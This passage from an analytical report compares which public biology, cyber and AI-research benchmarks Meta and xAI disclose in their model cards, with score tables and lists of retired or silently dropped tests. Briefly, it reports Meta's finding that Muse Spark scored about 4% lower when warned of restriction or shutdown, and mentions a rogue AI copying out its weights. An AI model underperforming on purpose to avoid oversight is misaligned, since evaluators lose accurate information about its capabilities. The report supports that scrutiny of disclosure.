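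Meta gave no such results for Llama 4, though it advertised the model's rank on a chatbot leaderboard where it had tested other, undisclosed variants. Some of the missing scores eventually appeared in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which uses Llama 4 Maverick as a comparison model. Maverick scored 26.1% on VCT, above Anthropic's threshold for the test but below OpenAI's.

SecureBio published VCT shortly after the Llama 4 release, so Meta may not have had it in time. But WMDP and ProtocolQA had been public since 2024. Maverick scored 85.9% on WMDP's biology questions, only 2.5 points below Muse Spark, and 64.7% on ProtocolQA.

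If Meta omits a test score for an open-weight model like Llama 4, outsiders can run the test themselves without Meta's permission. However, Meta cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so an alarming result would come too late to prevent their release. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer for access, but the developer can still add safeguards or take the model offline.

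### The Muse Spark report

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in its assistant, Meta AI, and kept the weights private. Meta said it had evaluated the model extensively before deployment (Fortune, 2026). It published the report with the results 20 days after the launch, a delay almost as long as Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Meta tested the model under a new policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which adds "loss of control" to the risks covered by its older policy. This category includes the risk that AI speeds up its own development so much that Meta's testing can't keep up, so Meta now has a reason to report tests of how well its models do AI research. Under the framework, a model is "high risk" if it could contribute substantially to one of several catastrophic scenarios. Meta can release such a model only after safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

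**Biology.** Muse Spark scored 49.7% on VCT, 87.3% on ProtocolQA, 88.4% on the biology part of WMDP and 85.6% on its chemistry part. The ProtocolQA score is about twice what OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had made the questions open-ended. Meta kept them multiple choice, let the model decline to answer, and counted only the questions the model attempted. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 77.5% when Meta tested it under the same rules.

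Meta excluded refused questions from its biology scores, and for WMDP it used a version of the model without refusal training. The caption to its summary table wrongly describes all the results as coming from the ordinary model. Meta thinks frontier models have largely saturated WMDP, but still reports it.

Meta also tested other companies' models and reported some scores missing from those companies' own model cards. Google gave no biology scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Meta measured 46.9% on VCT, 89.9% on ProtocolQA, and 90.1% and 85.6% on the two parts of WMDP. Meta left out Claude Opus 4.6 because that model refused too many questions.

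The strongest evidence for Meta's biology verdict came from in-house "bottleneck" tests developed with the company Faculty. These 44 tasks cover steps that might otherwise stop an attacker, such as making a chemical agent or planning an attack without being caught. Meta graded each answer against an expert's list of points and called it "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half of them. The table below shows how many tasks reached that level.

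| Bottleneck tests | Tasks | Muse Spark | Strongest open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Biological threats | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Carrying out an attack | 13 | 12 | 12 |

These counts come from Meta's charts. In the text, Meta gives Muse Spark's result on biological threats as 53%, which is impossible with 16 tasks.

Meta does not name the open-weight model, which it also used to grade every answer, including that model's own, so the comparison is not very reliable. If it is roughly right, people could already download a model about as helpful to an attacker as Muse Spark, and Meta's safeguards would not apply to it.

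Meta rated Muse Spark high risk in biology before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. It reported no scores on the public biology tests that would have changed the verdict. It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help a well-funded group develop a new biological weapon because, it said, Muse Spark was available only in Meta's own products.

**Cyber.** Muse Spark scored 65.4% on Cybench and 43.5% on CyberGym. Meta ran all 40 Cybench tasks and allowed up to 100 guesses at each task's hidden string. It disclosed that a limit of one guess would have lowered the score by 5.6 points. It also marked a few solutions as wrong because the model had found published answers.

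Meta ran Claude Opus 4.6 on its own CyberGym testing software to check whether the software was lowering Muse Spark's score. Claude scored 72.2%, higher than the 66.6% Anthropic had published, so the software probably didn't cause Muse Spark's weak result. This check makes the result easier to trust, and few developers publish one like it.

Meta's comparisons also show that Anthropic was still reporting an altered form of Cybench in February 2026. Meta quotes a score of 93.0% from the Opus 4.6 card, based on 37 of the 40 tasks. Cybench is absent from the later list for Opus 5, so Anthropic either retired it or silently dropped it.

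The rating of moderate cyber risk was based mainly on private tests by Irregular. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 tasks that each required a single attack skill, but completed none of the ten attacks in CyScenarioBench, which require moving through several machines. It often completed the early steps but then failed to move from one machine to the next.

**AI research.** On MLE-bench, Muse Spark won a medal in 15.8% of attempts, far below the 60% that Meta uses as a reference point for the skills needed to automate AI research. Meta ran only 30 of the 75 competitions, a subset OpenAI selected, so the cell is marked A. The model had 24 hours for each competition but submitted its final answer after an average of four hours.

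Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7%, but Meta found signs in their transcripts that they had memorized winning solutions, a serious problem for a test built from old public competitions. Software differences also affect scores. Meta measured 18.6% for GPT-5.4, while OpenAI had reported 23.33%.

Meta also ran AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks taken from recent papers. Muse Spark beat the best published human result on five of them, though not reliably.

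Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had previously examined. Meta therefore checked whether the model would deliberately do badly on six sets of biology and chemistry questions if warned that skilled models faced restriction or shutdown. Scores fell by about 4% on average, and the drop was statistically significant on both parts of WMDP. The drop was too small to change the biology verdict, and the model rarely mentioned being tested in the ordinary runs, but Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could hide such behaviour.

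### Later Muse models

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, repeats the five public tests in biology and cyber and adds ExploitGym. It refers readers to the first report for the bottleneck tests, so Meta did not update the in-house evidence behind its high-risk verdict in biology for the new model. This matters less because Meta kept the verdict.

Meta did change its cyber verdict, and could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high risk before safeguards. Scores had risen to 92.9% on Cybench and 59.0% on CyberGym, but the model scored only 0.8% on ExploitGym and 0.5% on CyScenarioBench. In April, Meta had treated failure at complete attacks as evidence of moderate risk. It reached the more cautious conclusion in July even though the model still almost always failed at them.

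One possible reason is that Meta now offered the model to outside developers, who could build their own tools around it. But Meta defines the threshold by the model's capabilities, not by the type of access. The wider release also makes the postponed biology assessment more important. In its summary of the biology results, Meta kept the high-risk verdict for known weapons but gave no verdict on new ones.

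The July report also lowers Muse Spark's average on BioDesign Tools, an in-house biology test, from the 46.2 given in the first report to 39.2. Meta may have changed the set of tasks, but the summary table does not explain the difference. The lower figure makes the improvement to 55.2 look almost twice as large.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that uses several agents to work on a problem. Meta ran fewer evaluations on this version and kept the same risk ratings. Free Systems' index of model cards lists cards for Muse Spark 1.2, from August, and 1.3, from September. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) draws on an evaluation report for 1.3. The table's cells for 1.2 and 1.3 are still empty.

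Meta's reporting on Muse Wonder is a step backwards, at least in timing, because the model came out before the full report. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), developers could use the model from 12 October, the day it was announced. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a model card with verdicts on all three kinds of risk and quotes Meta's promise of a full report "soon". Meta could not rule out high risk in biology and chemistry before safeguards were applied, and judged the remaining risk in every area to be moderate or lower. Pogorelec mentions no similar finding for cyber. If the card has none either, Meta gave its most capable model a milder cyber verdict than it gave Muse Spark 1.1, which would need explaining.

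### Open weights again

Meta still releases open-weight models. LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* lists two, Muse Glimmer with 30 billion parameters and Muse Spark Open with 816 billion. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* dates from August 2026.

Meta's safety case for the original Muse Spark does not apply to these models. Meta rated the risk as acceptable because Meta AI refuses dangerous requests and monitors users. It did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model to cause harm, because users had no access to the weights. With Muse Spark Open, users can remove the refusals and run the model where Meta can't see them. Meta would have to show that the model is much less capable than Muse Spark, or that it would add little to what attackers can already get elsewhere. Test scores would be important evidence for either argument, so a missing score would matter more here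 than for any closed Muse model.

### Why Meta started publishing scores

Meta announced the reports and the new framework on the day Muse Spark launched. It said the reports would show how it was meeting the framework's standards, including where its evaluations fell short. That statement doesn't explain why Meta decided to be more open than it had been with Llama 4.

California's Senate Bill 53, which sets disclosure rules for large developers, took effect in January 2026, three months before Muse Spark's release. The law could be why Meta published a report at all, and perhaps why it rewrote its policy. It is less likely to be why Meta ran so many public tests and compared its results with other companies'.

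Competitors' practice probably explains more of the content. Meta writes that it reports Cybench separately because government institutes and other AI companies use it. It also uses OpenAI's selection of MLE-bench competitions and quotes scores from OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards. Keeping Muse Spark closed gave Meta another reason to publish, since outsiders could no longer download the model and test it themselves.

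Meta had also reorganised its AI work, which it says began about eight months before Muse Spark. Its new Superintelligence Labs produced the reports, and new staff may have had different views about disclosure. The public record doesn't show which of these causes mattered most.

### Meta's entries in the table

The entries below are based on the Llama 4 release of April 2025 and the Muse reports of 28 April and 9 July 2026. Dashes and blanks mean the same as in OpenAI's table. "Open" marks a test missing from the Muse Spark 1.1 summary table, which covers only some of the tests Meta ran.

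| Public test | Llama 4 | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | | R: 49.7% | R: 52.0% | Llama 4: 26.1%, published in 2026 |
| ProtocolQA | N | R: 87.3% | R: 88.0% | Attempted questions only; Llama 4: 64.7%, published in 2026 |
| WMDP | N | R: 88.4%, 85.6% | R: 89.0%, 87.0% | Biology, then chemistry; Llama 4: 85.9%, 77.1%, published in 2026 |
| BioLP-bench | N | – | open | |
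| Cybench | N | R: 65.4% | R: 92.9% | Up to 100 guesses per task for Muse Spark |
| CVE-Bench | N | – | open | |
| CyberGym | | R: 43.5% | R: 59.0% | |
| SEC-bench Pro | | | open | |
| ExploitGym | | | R or A: 0.8% | Depends on the time limit; Meta's usual limit is 24 hours, not two |
| ExploitBench | | | open | |
| SRE-Bench | | | | |
| MLE-bench | N | A: 15.8% | open | 30 of 75 competitions |
| RE-Bench | N | – | open | |
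| PaperBench | N | – | open | |
| PostTrainBench | | – | open | |
| METR's time horizon | N | – | open | |

The late Llama 4 scores appear only as notes because each cell records what Meta disclosed when it released the model.

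## xAI's Grok model cards

xAI's shortest card covers the most public biology tests. The six-page card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, has a score on all four such tests in the table, more than any card examined from the other four developers. But none of the Grok cards examined has a score on the five public tests of autonomy and AI research, and xAI stopped reporting two tests, BioLP-bench and Cybench, without giving a reason.

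Elon Musk founded xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The company has signed its model cards "SpaceXAI" since July 2026 and treats "xAI" and "SpaceXAI" as interchangeable.

### Launches without a card

Musk unveiled Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025 in a livestream that promoted its benchmark scores, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The next day, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that it had no model card. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had not published safety tests for earlier Grok models, although, like Google, it had made commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024.

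xAI did not respond when Fortune asked whether a card existed or would be released. The closest thing to an answer came from Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety. He wrote on X that the company had run dangerous-capability tests, but gave no results.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" 20 August, six weeks after the launch. An earlier version may have existed. If not, this was about twice as long as the delays for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Muse Spark. The card supports Hendrycks's statement that xAI had run the tests, and its results were worth knowing in July. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and wrote that Grok 4's abilities there "significantly exceed human expert baselines".

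A year later, xAI again released a model before its card. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, and Forkast complained that the model had no system card or safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the release.

### The early cards

In the first Grok model cards, xAI reported only dangerous-capability tests that others had built. For Grok 4, it reported WMDP, VCT, BioLP-bench, Cybench and MakeMeSay, an OpenAI test in which one model tries to manipulate another into saying a codeword. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) adds three parts of LAB-Bench: ProtocolQA, FigQA (reading scientific figures) and CloningScenarios (planning genetic cloning).

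xAI ran only the VCT questions without images on both models, which makes these cells an A. Grok 4 scored 60% through the API, the version for developers, and 71% in the consumer apps. xAI doesn't explain the difference, though the apps may have given the model extra tools. The Grok 4.1 card repeats only the lower figure, so the new model's 61% looks like a small improvement.

On BioLP-bench, where human experts scored 38%, Grok 4 scored 47% and Grok 4.1 scored 37%. xAI did not comment on the drop. It then left the test out of its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, which is why that cell is a D. Without a score, readers cannot tell whether performance recovered or fell further.

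The Grok 4.20 card also lists Grok 4's VCT score as 55%, down from 60%, without explanation. xAI had probably started using the questions with images, since it no longer mentions a text-only restriction and had trained the new model to handle images better. Grok 4.20 scored 54%. The cell is provisionally an R.

xAI writes in the Grok 4.20 model card that the model does worse than humans on CloningScenarios, but the card's own table gives the model 67% and humans 60%. The same sentence in the Grok 4.1 card was correct, since that model scored 46%. xAI seems to have reused the text without checking it against the new results.

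xAI reported that Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. It argued that the model did not exceed the current frontier and therefore did not substantially increase the risk. Grok 4.20 was indeed below the frontier, since Anthropic had reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. But a comparison with other companies' models doesn't show how much harm Grok could do.

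xAI took the capability scores in all three cards with its safeguards removed. This should make them better measures of what the models know than scores lowered by refusals. However, xAI doesn't say whether it also undid the training that teaches Grok to refuse, as Anthropic did with its "helpful-only" model.

### Why a six-page card fills more columns

The Grok 4.1 card has results for all four biology columns, while Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, at more than 200 pages, has results for one. This is mostly because the public tests take less work. A small team can download WMDP, ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench, run them automatically and report each result on one line. Much of Anthropic's biology section covers expert reviews, planning exercises and commissioned tests, which take far more work and don't fall under any of the columns.

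xAI also kept using tests that other companies had come to consider uninformative. Grok 4 already scored 87% on the biology part of WMDP, and Grok 4.6 scored 90% a year later, so the test says little about what changed in between.

Hendrycks's role may be another reason for xAI's choices. His Center for AI Safety helped build WMDP, and he co-authored the VCT paper.

The early cards let readers compare Grok's scores with other models' and see when xAI stops reporting a test, but they give little of the evidence needed to judge whether someone could use the model to make a weapon. The Grok 4 card reports that outside testing found the model less able than a human professional to carry out complete cyberattacks, but it doesn't name the tester or give a score.

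### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

The number of public dangerous-capability tests in xAI's Grok model cards barely changed as the cards grew longer. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, in the newsletter Free Systems, 2026) calls Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with extensive documentation. That is roughly right about length, although the Grok 4.5 card already had 22 pages, but it is wrong about these tests.

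| Card | Approximate length | Public tests in the table with a score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 8 pages | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 6 pages | 5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 8 pages | 4 |
| Grok 4.5, first version | 22 pages | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 40 pages | 5 |

Most of the new pages in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) cover coding, office work and engineering. xAI writes that the card's main purpose is to show where the model is most useful. The biology and cyber sections take up about six pages.

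**Biology.** Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on VCT, roughly ten points higher than GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI and Anthropic treat those models as having reached their first biology thresholds. xAI writes that Grok 4.6 is below the company's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses) and would give "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". xAI doesn't list these thresholds next to the scores, so readers can't tell how close the model came to them. It also doesn't explain why its conclusion sounds milder than the one it reached about Grok 4, which scored lower on VCT.

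xAI changed ProtocolQA to an open-ended form with Grok 4.5, so the cell becomes an A. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% and Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%, a fall that xAI doesn't discuss. Astra scored only about half as much on OpenAI's open-ended version. The two companies probably set or grade the questions differently, since a gap that large is hard to explain by the models alone.

The two published versions of the Grok 4.5 card differ on whether safeguards were in place during the WMDP test. In the first, xAI wrote that it had scored WMDP under the safeguards used at release. In the revised version, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* dated 20 July, the company wrote that it had run the biology section's tests without safeguards unless otherwise stated. Both versions report the same WMDP scores, so one description must be wrong unless xAI reran the test and got identical scores.

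**Cyber.** xAI replaced Cybench with CyberGym in the Grok 4.5 card and gave no reason, though it could reasonably have said that Cybench had become too easy for the best models. The cell is a provisional D because xAI released Grok 4.3 between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 and may have explained the change then.

The first Grok 4.5 card also left out the cyber part of WMDP, which xAI had reported for every earlier model whose card is examined here. xAI published the score a month later as a comparison figure in the Grok 4.6 card. It was 83.2%, down from 91% for Grok 4.20. Like Meta with its late Llama 4 scores, xAI released the omitted result only when it needed it for a newer model.

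xAI first reported a CyberGym score of 80.4% for Grok 4.5, the highest in a chart of three models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.0% because it refused every task, which xAI disclosed in a footnote. In the revised card, xAI took other developers' scores from their own model cards, using results without safeguards where possible. This raised Opus 4.8 to 78.1%, and with more models in the chart, Grok 4.5 fell to third.

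That was a clear improvement, but the figures changed again in August. The Grok 4.6 card lists Grok 4.5's score as 79.0% instead of the 80.4% xAI originally published, so Grok 4.6's 79.7% appears as a small gain rather than a small loss. GPT-5.5's score also rose from 73.7% to 81.8%, and xAI explains neither change.

The revised Grok 4.5 card also attributes a CyberGym score of 83.8% to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, which means Anthropic was still reporting the test in June 2026. It attributes a score of 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to OpenAI's card, but that card's dangerous-capabilities section has no CyberGym score. The figure may come from another part of the card or from the launch page.

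xAI added CVE-Bench with Grok 4.6, which scored 39.8%. OpenAI retired the same test as saturated three weeks later. The two companies' setups may differ, but CVE-Bench could still measure progress in Grok.

xAI now also gives outsiders more access. It provided testers with an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and says they corroborated its cyber results, though it doesn't name them. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes a separate biology analysis by the company LatchBio.

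Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that xAI claimed records on two tests of how well a model blocks malicious requests, one from LatchBio and one, HackerBench, from xAI itself. These results concern safeguards and would not fill any of the sixteen columns, so the cells for Grok 4.7 are still empty.

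### What xAI's framework promised

xAI's safety policy says that the company will measure three kinds of behaviour. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists them as potential for abuse, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks; concerning tendencies, such as deceiving users; and dual-use capabilities, such as hacking. It also names WMDP as one of xAI's benchmarks. The 2025 cards, which follow an earlier version of the policy, use the same three categories.

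By that standard, xAI largely did what it promised. Every model card examined includes all three kinds of tests and a WMDP score. But the categories are so broad that a multiple-choice test can satisfy the capabilities category.

xAI has also stopped testing one risk that it had assessed under this policy. In the Grok 4.20 card, it named harmful manipulation as one of three areas of dangerous capability and measured it with MakeMeSay, which the model won only 8% of the time. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards have no test of manipulation and don't explain why. MakeMeSay was a weak test, and xAI itself called it "particularly simple", but that was a reason to find a better one.

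The cards are less thorough on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI. In the Grok 4 card, xAI gave the example of a rogue AI that copies its own weights out of the company, and wrote that this would require skill at manipulation and hacking. Through Grok 4.20, xAI tested for those two skills and for tendencies such as lying. It did not test whether Grok could work on its own for long periods or do AI research.

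### AI research

The Grok 4.5 card was the first of these with a section on AI research. It reports an in-house test of 29 tasks from xAI engineers' work, such as working out why a training run went wrong. It also reports RelBench, a public test of machine learning on databases, which has no column in the table because it covers only a narrow part of AI research. xAI dropped RelBench from the Grok 4.6 card without comment and added two more in-house tests.

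| In-house test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' everyday tasks | 57.1% | 61.1% | 52.6% | 52.1% |
| Changes to the code that serves the model | 41.3% | 46.9% | 43.0% | 44.1% |
| Writing faster code for AI chips | 29.7% | 37.2% | 48.1% | 34.4% |

Grok 4.6 scores highest on the two tests that xAI drew directly from its own work, but well below Opus 5 on the third, which is modelled on a public benchmark. xAI may have tuned Grok for its own tasks, but outsiders can't check this.

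xAI also describes an experiment in which an early version of Grok 4.6 tried to make its own chat service faster. In five hours, it tested 297 possible improvements and submitted seven. Three are now in use. Together they speed up the reading of prompts by 3.1% and the writing of answers by 1.5%. The gains are small, but this is direct evidence that the model can do useful work on its own development.

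xAI presents all of this as a selling point. It calls the section "R&D enablement" and hopes that models will help to build better models. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar evidence to judge whether automated research has become dangerous. xAI sets no such threshold in either card, so a higher score could not trigger stronger safeguards there.

### xAI's entries in the table

The entries below use xAI's model cards for Grok 4 (20 August 2025), Grok 4.1 (17 November 2025), Grok 4.20 (7 April 2026), Grok 4.5 (revised 20 July 2026) and Grok 4.6 (revised 17 August 2026). The cells for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4 Fast (xAI, *Grok 4 Fast Model Card*, 2025) are still empty. A score for either model, or one on a launch page, could change some of the N entries.

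| Public test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | A: 60% | A: 61% | R: 54%, provisional | R: 65.5% | R: 67.4% | Text-only questions for the first two |
| ProtocolQA | N | R: 79% | R: 79% | A: 87.0% | A: 79.6% | Open-ended from Grok 4.5 |
| WMDP | R: 87%, 83% | R: 87%, 84% | R: 91%, 90% | R: 90.9%, 87.3% | R: 90.0%, 85.3% | Biology, then chemistry |
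| BioLP-bench | R: 47% | R: 37% | D | still missing | still missing | |
| Cybench | R: 43% | R: 39% | R: 53% | D, provisional | still missing | |
| CVE-Bench | N | N | N | N | R: 39.8% | The Grok 4.6 card gives 35.2% for Grok 4.5 |
| CyberGym | N | N | N | R: 80.4% | R: 79.7% | The Grok 4.6 card gives 79.0% for Grok 4.5 |
| SEC-bench Pro | | | | N | N | |
| ExploitGym | | | | N | N | |
| ExploitBench | | | | N | N | |
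| SRE-Bench | | | | | N or blank | Released at about the same time as the Grok 4.6 card |
| MLE-bench | N | N | N | N | N | |
| RE-Bench | N | N | N | N | N | |
| PaperBench | N | N | N | N | N | |
| PostTrainBench | | | N | N | N | |
| METR's time horizon | N | N | N | N | N | |

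## The five developers in one table

None of the sixteen public tests has a score in all five developers' cards. VCT comes closest, with scores in four. Seven tests have a score from only one developer, and three have none.

The table shows each developer's newest flagship model whose cells are filled. Every developer has since released a newer model, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Google has two rows because nearly all of Gemini 4 Argon's cells are unfilled, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is its most recent large model with a complete row. Counts in this section use the Gemini 3.1 Pro row unless they mention launch pages.

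| Model | VCT | ProtocolQA | WMDP | BioLP-bench | Cybench | CVE-Bench | CyberGym | SEC-bench Pro | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | SRE-Bench | MLE-bench | RE-Bench | PaperBench | PostTrainBench | METR horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | R | A | N | N | N | T | ? | A | A | R | R | A | N | gone | A | ? |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | R | gone | N | N | gone | N | T | N | R | R | N | N | gone | N | N | N |
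| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | D | D | D or gone | N | N | N | N | | | | | N | A | N | N | N |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | L | L | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | R | R | R | ? | R | ? | R | ? | R or A | ? | | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | R | A | R | gone | gone | R | R | N | N | N | N or blank | N | N | N | N | N |

The table uses the same codes as the rest of the report: R (reported), A (altered form), L (launch page only), T (announced retirement), D (silent drop) and N (never reported). No cell has an O. "Gone" means the developer reported the test for an earlier model but stopped reporting it before this one. A question mark indicates an open cell, and a blank means the test did not yet exist.

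Some cells that had a dash in the developers' own tables now have an N or "gone" because of two 2025 lists from the Future of Life Institute. The July list covers the dangerous-capability tests that seven developers had reported by then, and the November list covers eight developers. Anthropic's entry for Claude Opus 4 includes 39 Cybench challenges and part of LAB-Bench, including ProtocolQA, so Anthropic once reported both tests and has since stopped. It had also run some of RE-Bench on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For OpenAI's o3, the July list includes an outside evaluation by METR, which may have included a time horizon, so that cell stays open. The N entries are less certain than the scores because a launch page or a minor model's card could prove any of them wrong.

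### Reading down the columns

| Developers with a score in the card | Tests |
|---|---|
| Five | None |
| Four | VCT |
| Three | ProtocolQA, ExploitGym |
| Two | WMDP, CyberGym, ExploitBench |
| One | Cybench, CVE-Bench, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench, MLE-bench, RE-Bench, PostTrainBench |
| None | BioLP-bench, PaperBench, METR's time horizon |

The table has 80 cells, of which 23 contain scores and five are blank. OpenAI has eight scores, Meta six, xAI five, Anthropic three and Google one. If Google's Argon report has a VCT score, VCT will be the only test that all five developers report. Counting launch pages would raise the number of developers reporting ExploitGym to four and SEC-bench Pro to two.

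The developers' reporting overlaps most in biology. The four biology columns hold nine of a possible 20 scores, and three of the four tests have scores from at least two developers.

Cyber has more scores, eleven out of a possible 30, but they are spread over seven tests. Meta and xAI mostly report the older ones (Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym), while OpenAI and Anthropic have moved to tests published since May 2026. Only ExploitGym has scores from both groups, and Muse Spark 1.1 solved almost none of it. The older tests may suit weaker models better, but the split still prevents readers from comparing all four companies' models on one cyber scale.

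AI research has the least coverage, with three scores in 25 cells, two from OpenAI and one from Google. No two developers report the same test. Meta reported MLE-bench for the first Muse Spark and may have done so again for version 1.1. If it did, the MLE-bench column would have scores from two developers, but they wouldn't be comparable because the two companies altered the test in different ways.

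### Which pairs of developers share a test

Google reports no tests in common with any of the other four developers. The six pairs among those four are listed below.

| Pair | Tests with a score from both | Left without altered forms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and xAI | VCT, ProtocolQA, WMDP, CyberGym | VCT, WMDP, CyberGym |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | VCT, ExploitGym, ExploitBench | VCT, ExploitBench |
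| OpenAI and Meta | VCT, ProtocolQA, ExploitGym | VCT |
| Anthropic and Meta | VCT, ExploitGym | VCT, perhaps ExploitGym |
| OpenAI and xAI | VCT, ProtocolQA | VCT |
| Anthropic and xAI | VCT | VCT |

The five developers form ten pairs, so across sixteen tests there could be 160 matches, where both developers in a pair report the same test. The cards contain 15 matches, or nine or ten without altered versions of the tests. Six of those are on VCT.

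Meta and xAI are the easiest pair to compare because they share three unaltered tests in two domains. The table makes OpenAI and Anthropic look more comparable than they are. Both ran ExploitBench in its official form, but OpenAI took the best result from five attempts at each flaw, while Anthropic averaged over its runs. VCT is therefore the only test on which the two can be compared.

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, can be compared with Mythos 5.1 on a cyber test as well, though only by reading values off charts. Both have ExploitGym results under the official two-hour limit.

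Including the scores from Google's launch page would add two matches with OpenAI and one each with Anthropic and Meta, but none of these matches can be relied on while Google's test settings are unknown.

This table leaves out test conditions that can change a score more than a new model does. For example, when Google recalculated a result on its AI research test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

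### The VCT column in full

VCT is the best-covered test and has existed long enough to show two generations of models.

| Developer | 2025 model | Form used in 2025 | 2026 model | Score in 2026 | Refused questions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | One correct answer | GPT-6 Astra | 55.78% | Counted as wrong |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Standard | Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Probably few |
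| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One correct answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Not reported | Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.0% | Probably excluded |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Questions without images | Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | Probably few |

In 2025, four developers reported a score. Anthropic used the original test and the other three used an altered form, so Anthropic's score can't be compared with theirs.

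The form of the test made a large difference to the scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that OpenAI asked o3 to pick one correct answer, and that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested the same two models in its recommended form, now the standard one, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point gain that the easier form had hidden. OpenAI couldn't have followed the recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 card. OpenAI and Google had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

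In 2026, four developers again reported a score. This time all four used the standard form, so all four scores can be kept.

The remaining difference is how developers handle refusals, which can be partly corrected. OpenAI gives Astra 55.78% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.11% with refusals counted as right, so Astra refused about 7% of the questions. Excluding those questions, as Meta does, raises Astra's score to about 60% (55.78 ÷ 92.67). Anthropic and xAI tested versions that were likely to refuse few questions. On this roughly common basis, Grok 4.6 scores 67%, Astra 60%, Mythos 5.1 58% and Muse Spark 1.1 52%.

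The correction moves Astra from third place to second, ahead of Mythos 5.1. But on a test of 322 questions, sampling error is about five points either way, so the order of those two is unknown. Grok's lead over Muse Spark is too large for sampling error to explain. Grok's lead over Astra is less certain, because Astra might have answered many of the refused questions correctly. The best column in the table therefore supports one firm ranking, Grok above Muse Spark, and perhaps a second, Grok above Astra.

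### Retirements and silent drops

The next table lists every case where a developer stopped reporting one of the sixteen tests, under the first model known to lack a reported result. It leaves out in-house tests and public tests without a column.

| Developer | First model known to lack the test | Announced retirement | Silent drop | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | | PaperBench (provisional) | |
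| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | CVE-Bench | | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | | | RE-Bench |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | CyberGym | | Cybench |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1, or an earlier model | | | ProtocolQA |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | | VCT, ProtocolQA, WMDP | |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | | | MLE-bench |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | | BioLP-bench | |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | | Cybench (provisional) | |

(Anthropic gave its reason for retiring CyberGym in the later card for Mythos 5.1. WMDP may already have been missing for Gemini 3 Pro.)

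There are two announced retirements, six silent drops and four unclear cases. Silent drops would equal announced retirements at six each if all four unclear cases were announced, and would outnumber them ten to two if none were.

Both announced retirements are of cyber tests, and both were announced in the first three days of September 2026. Four of the six unannounced drops are of biology tests. Google made three of those four, all in one short card, so the concentration in biology depends heavily on a single document.

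If the table included the tests it leaves out, OpenAI would look considerably more open and Google somewhat more open, because both gave reasons for retiring several of those tests.

### The same count for 2025

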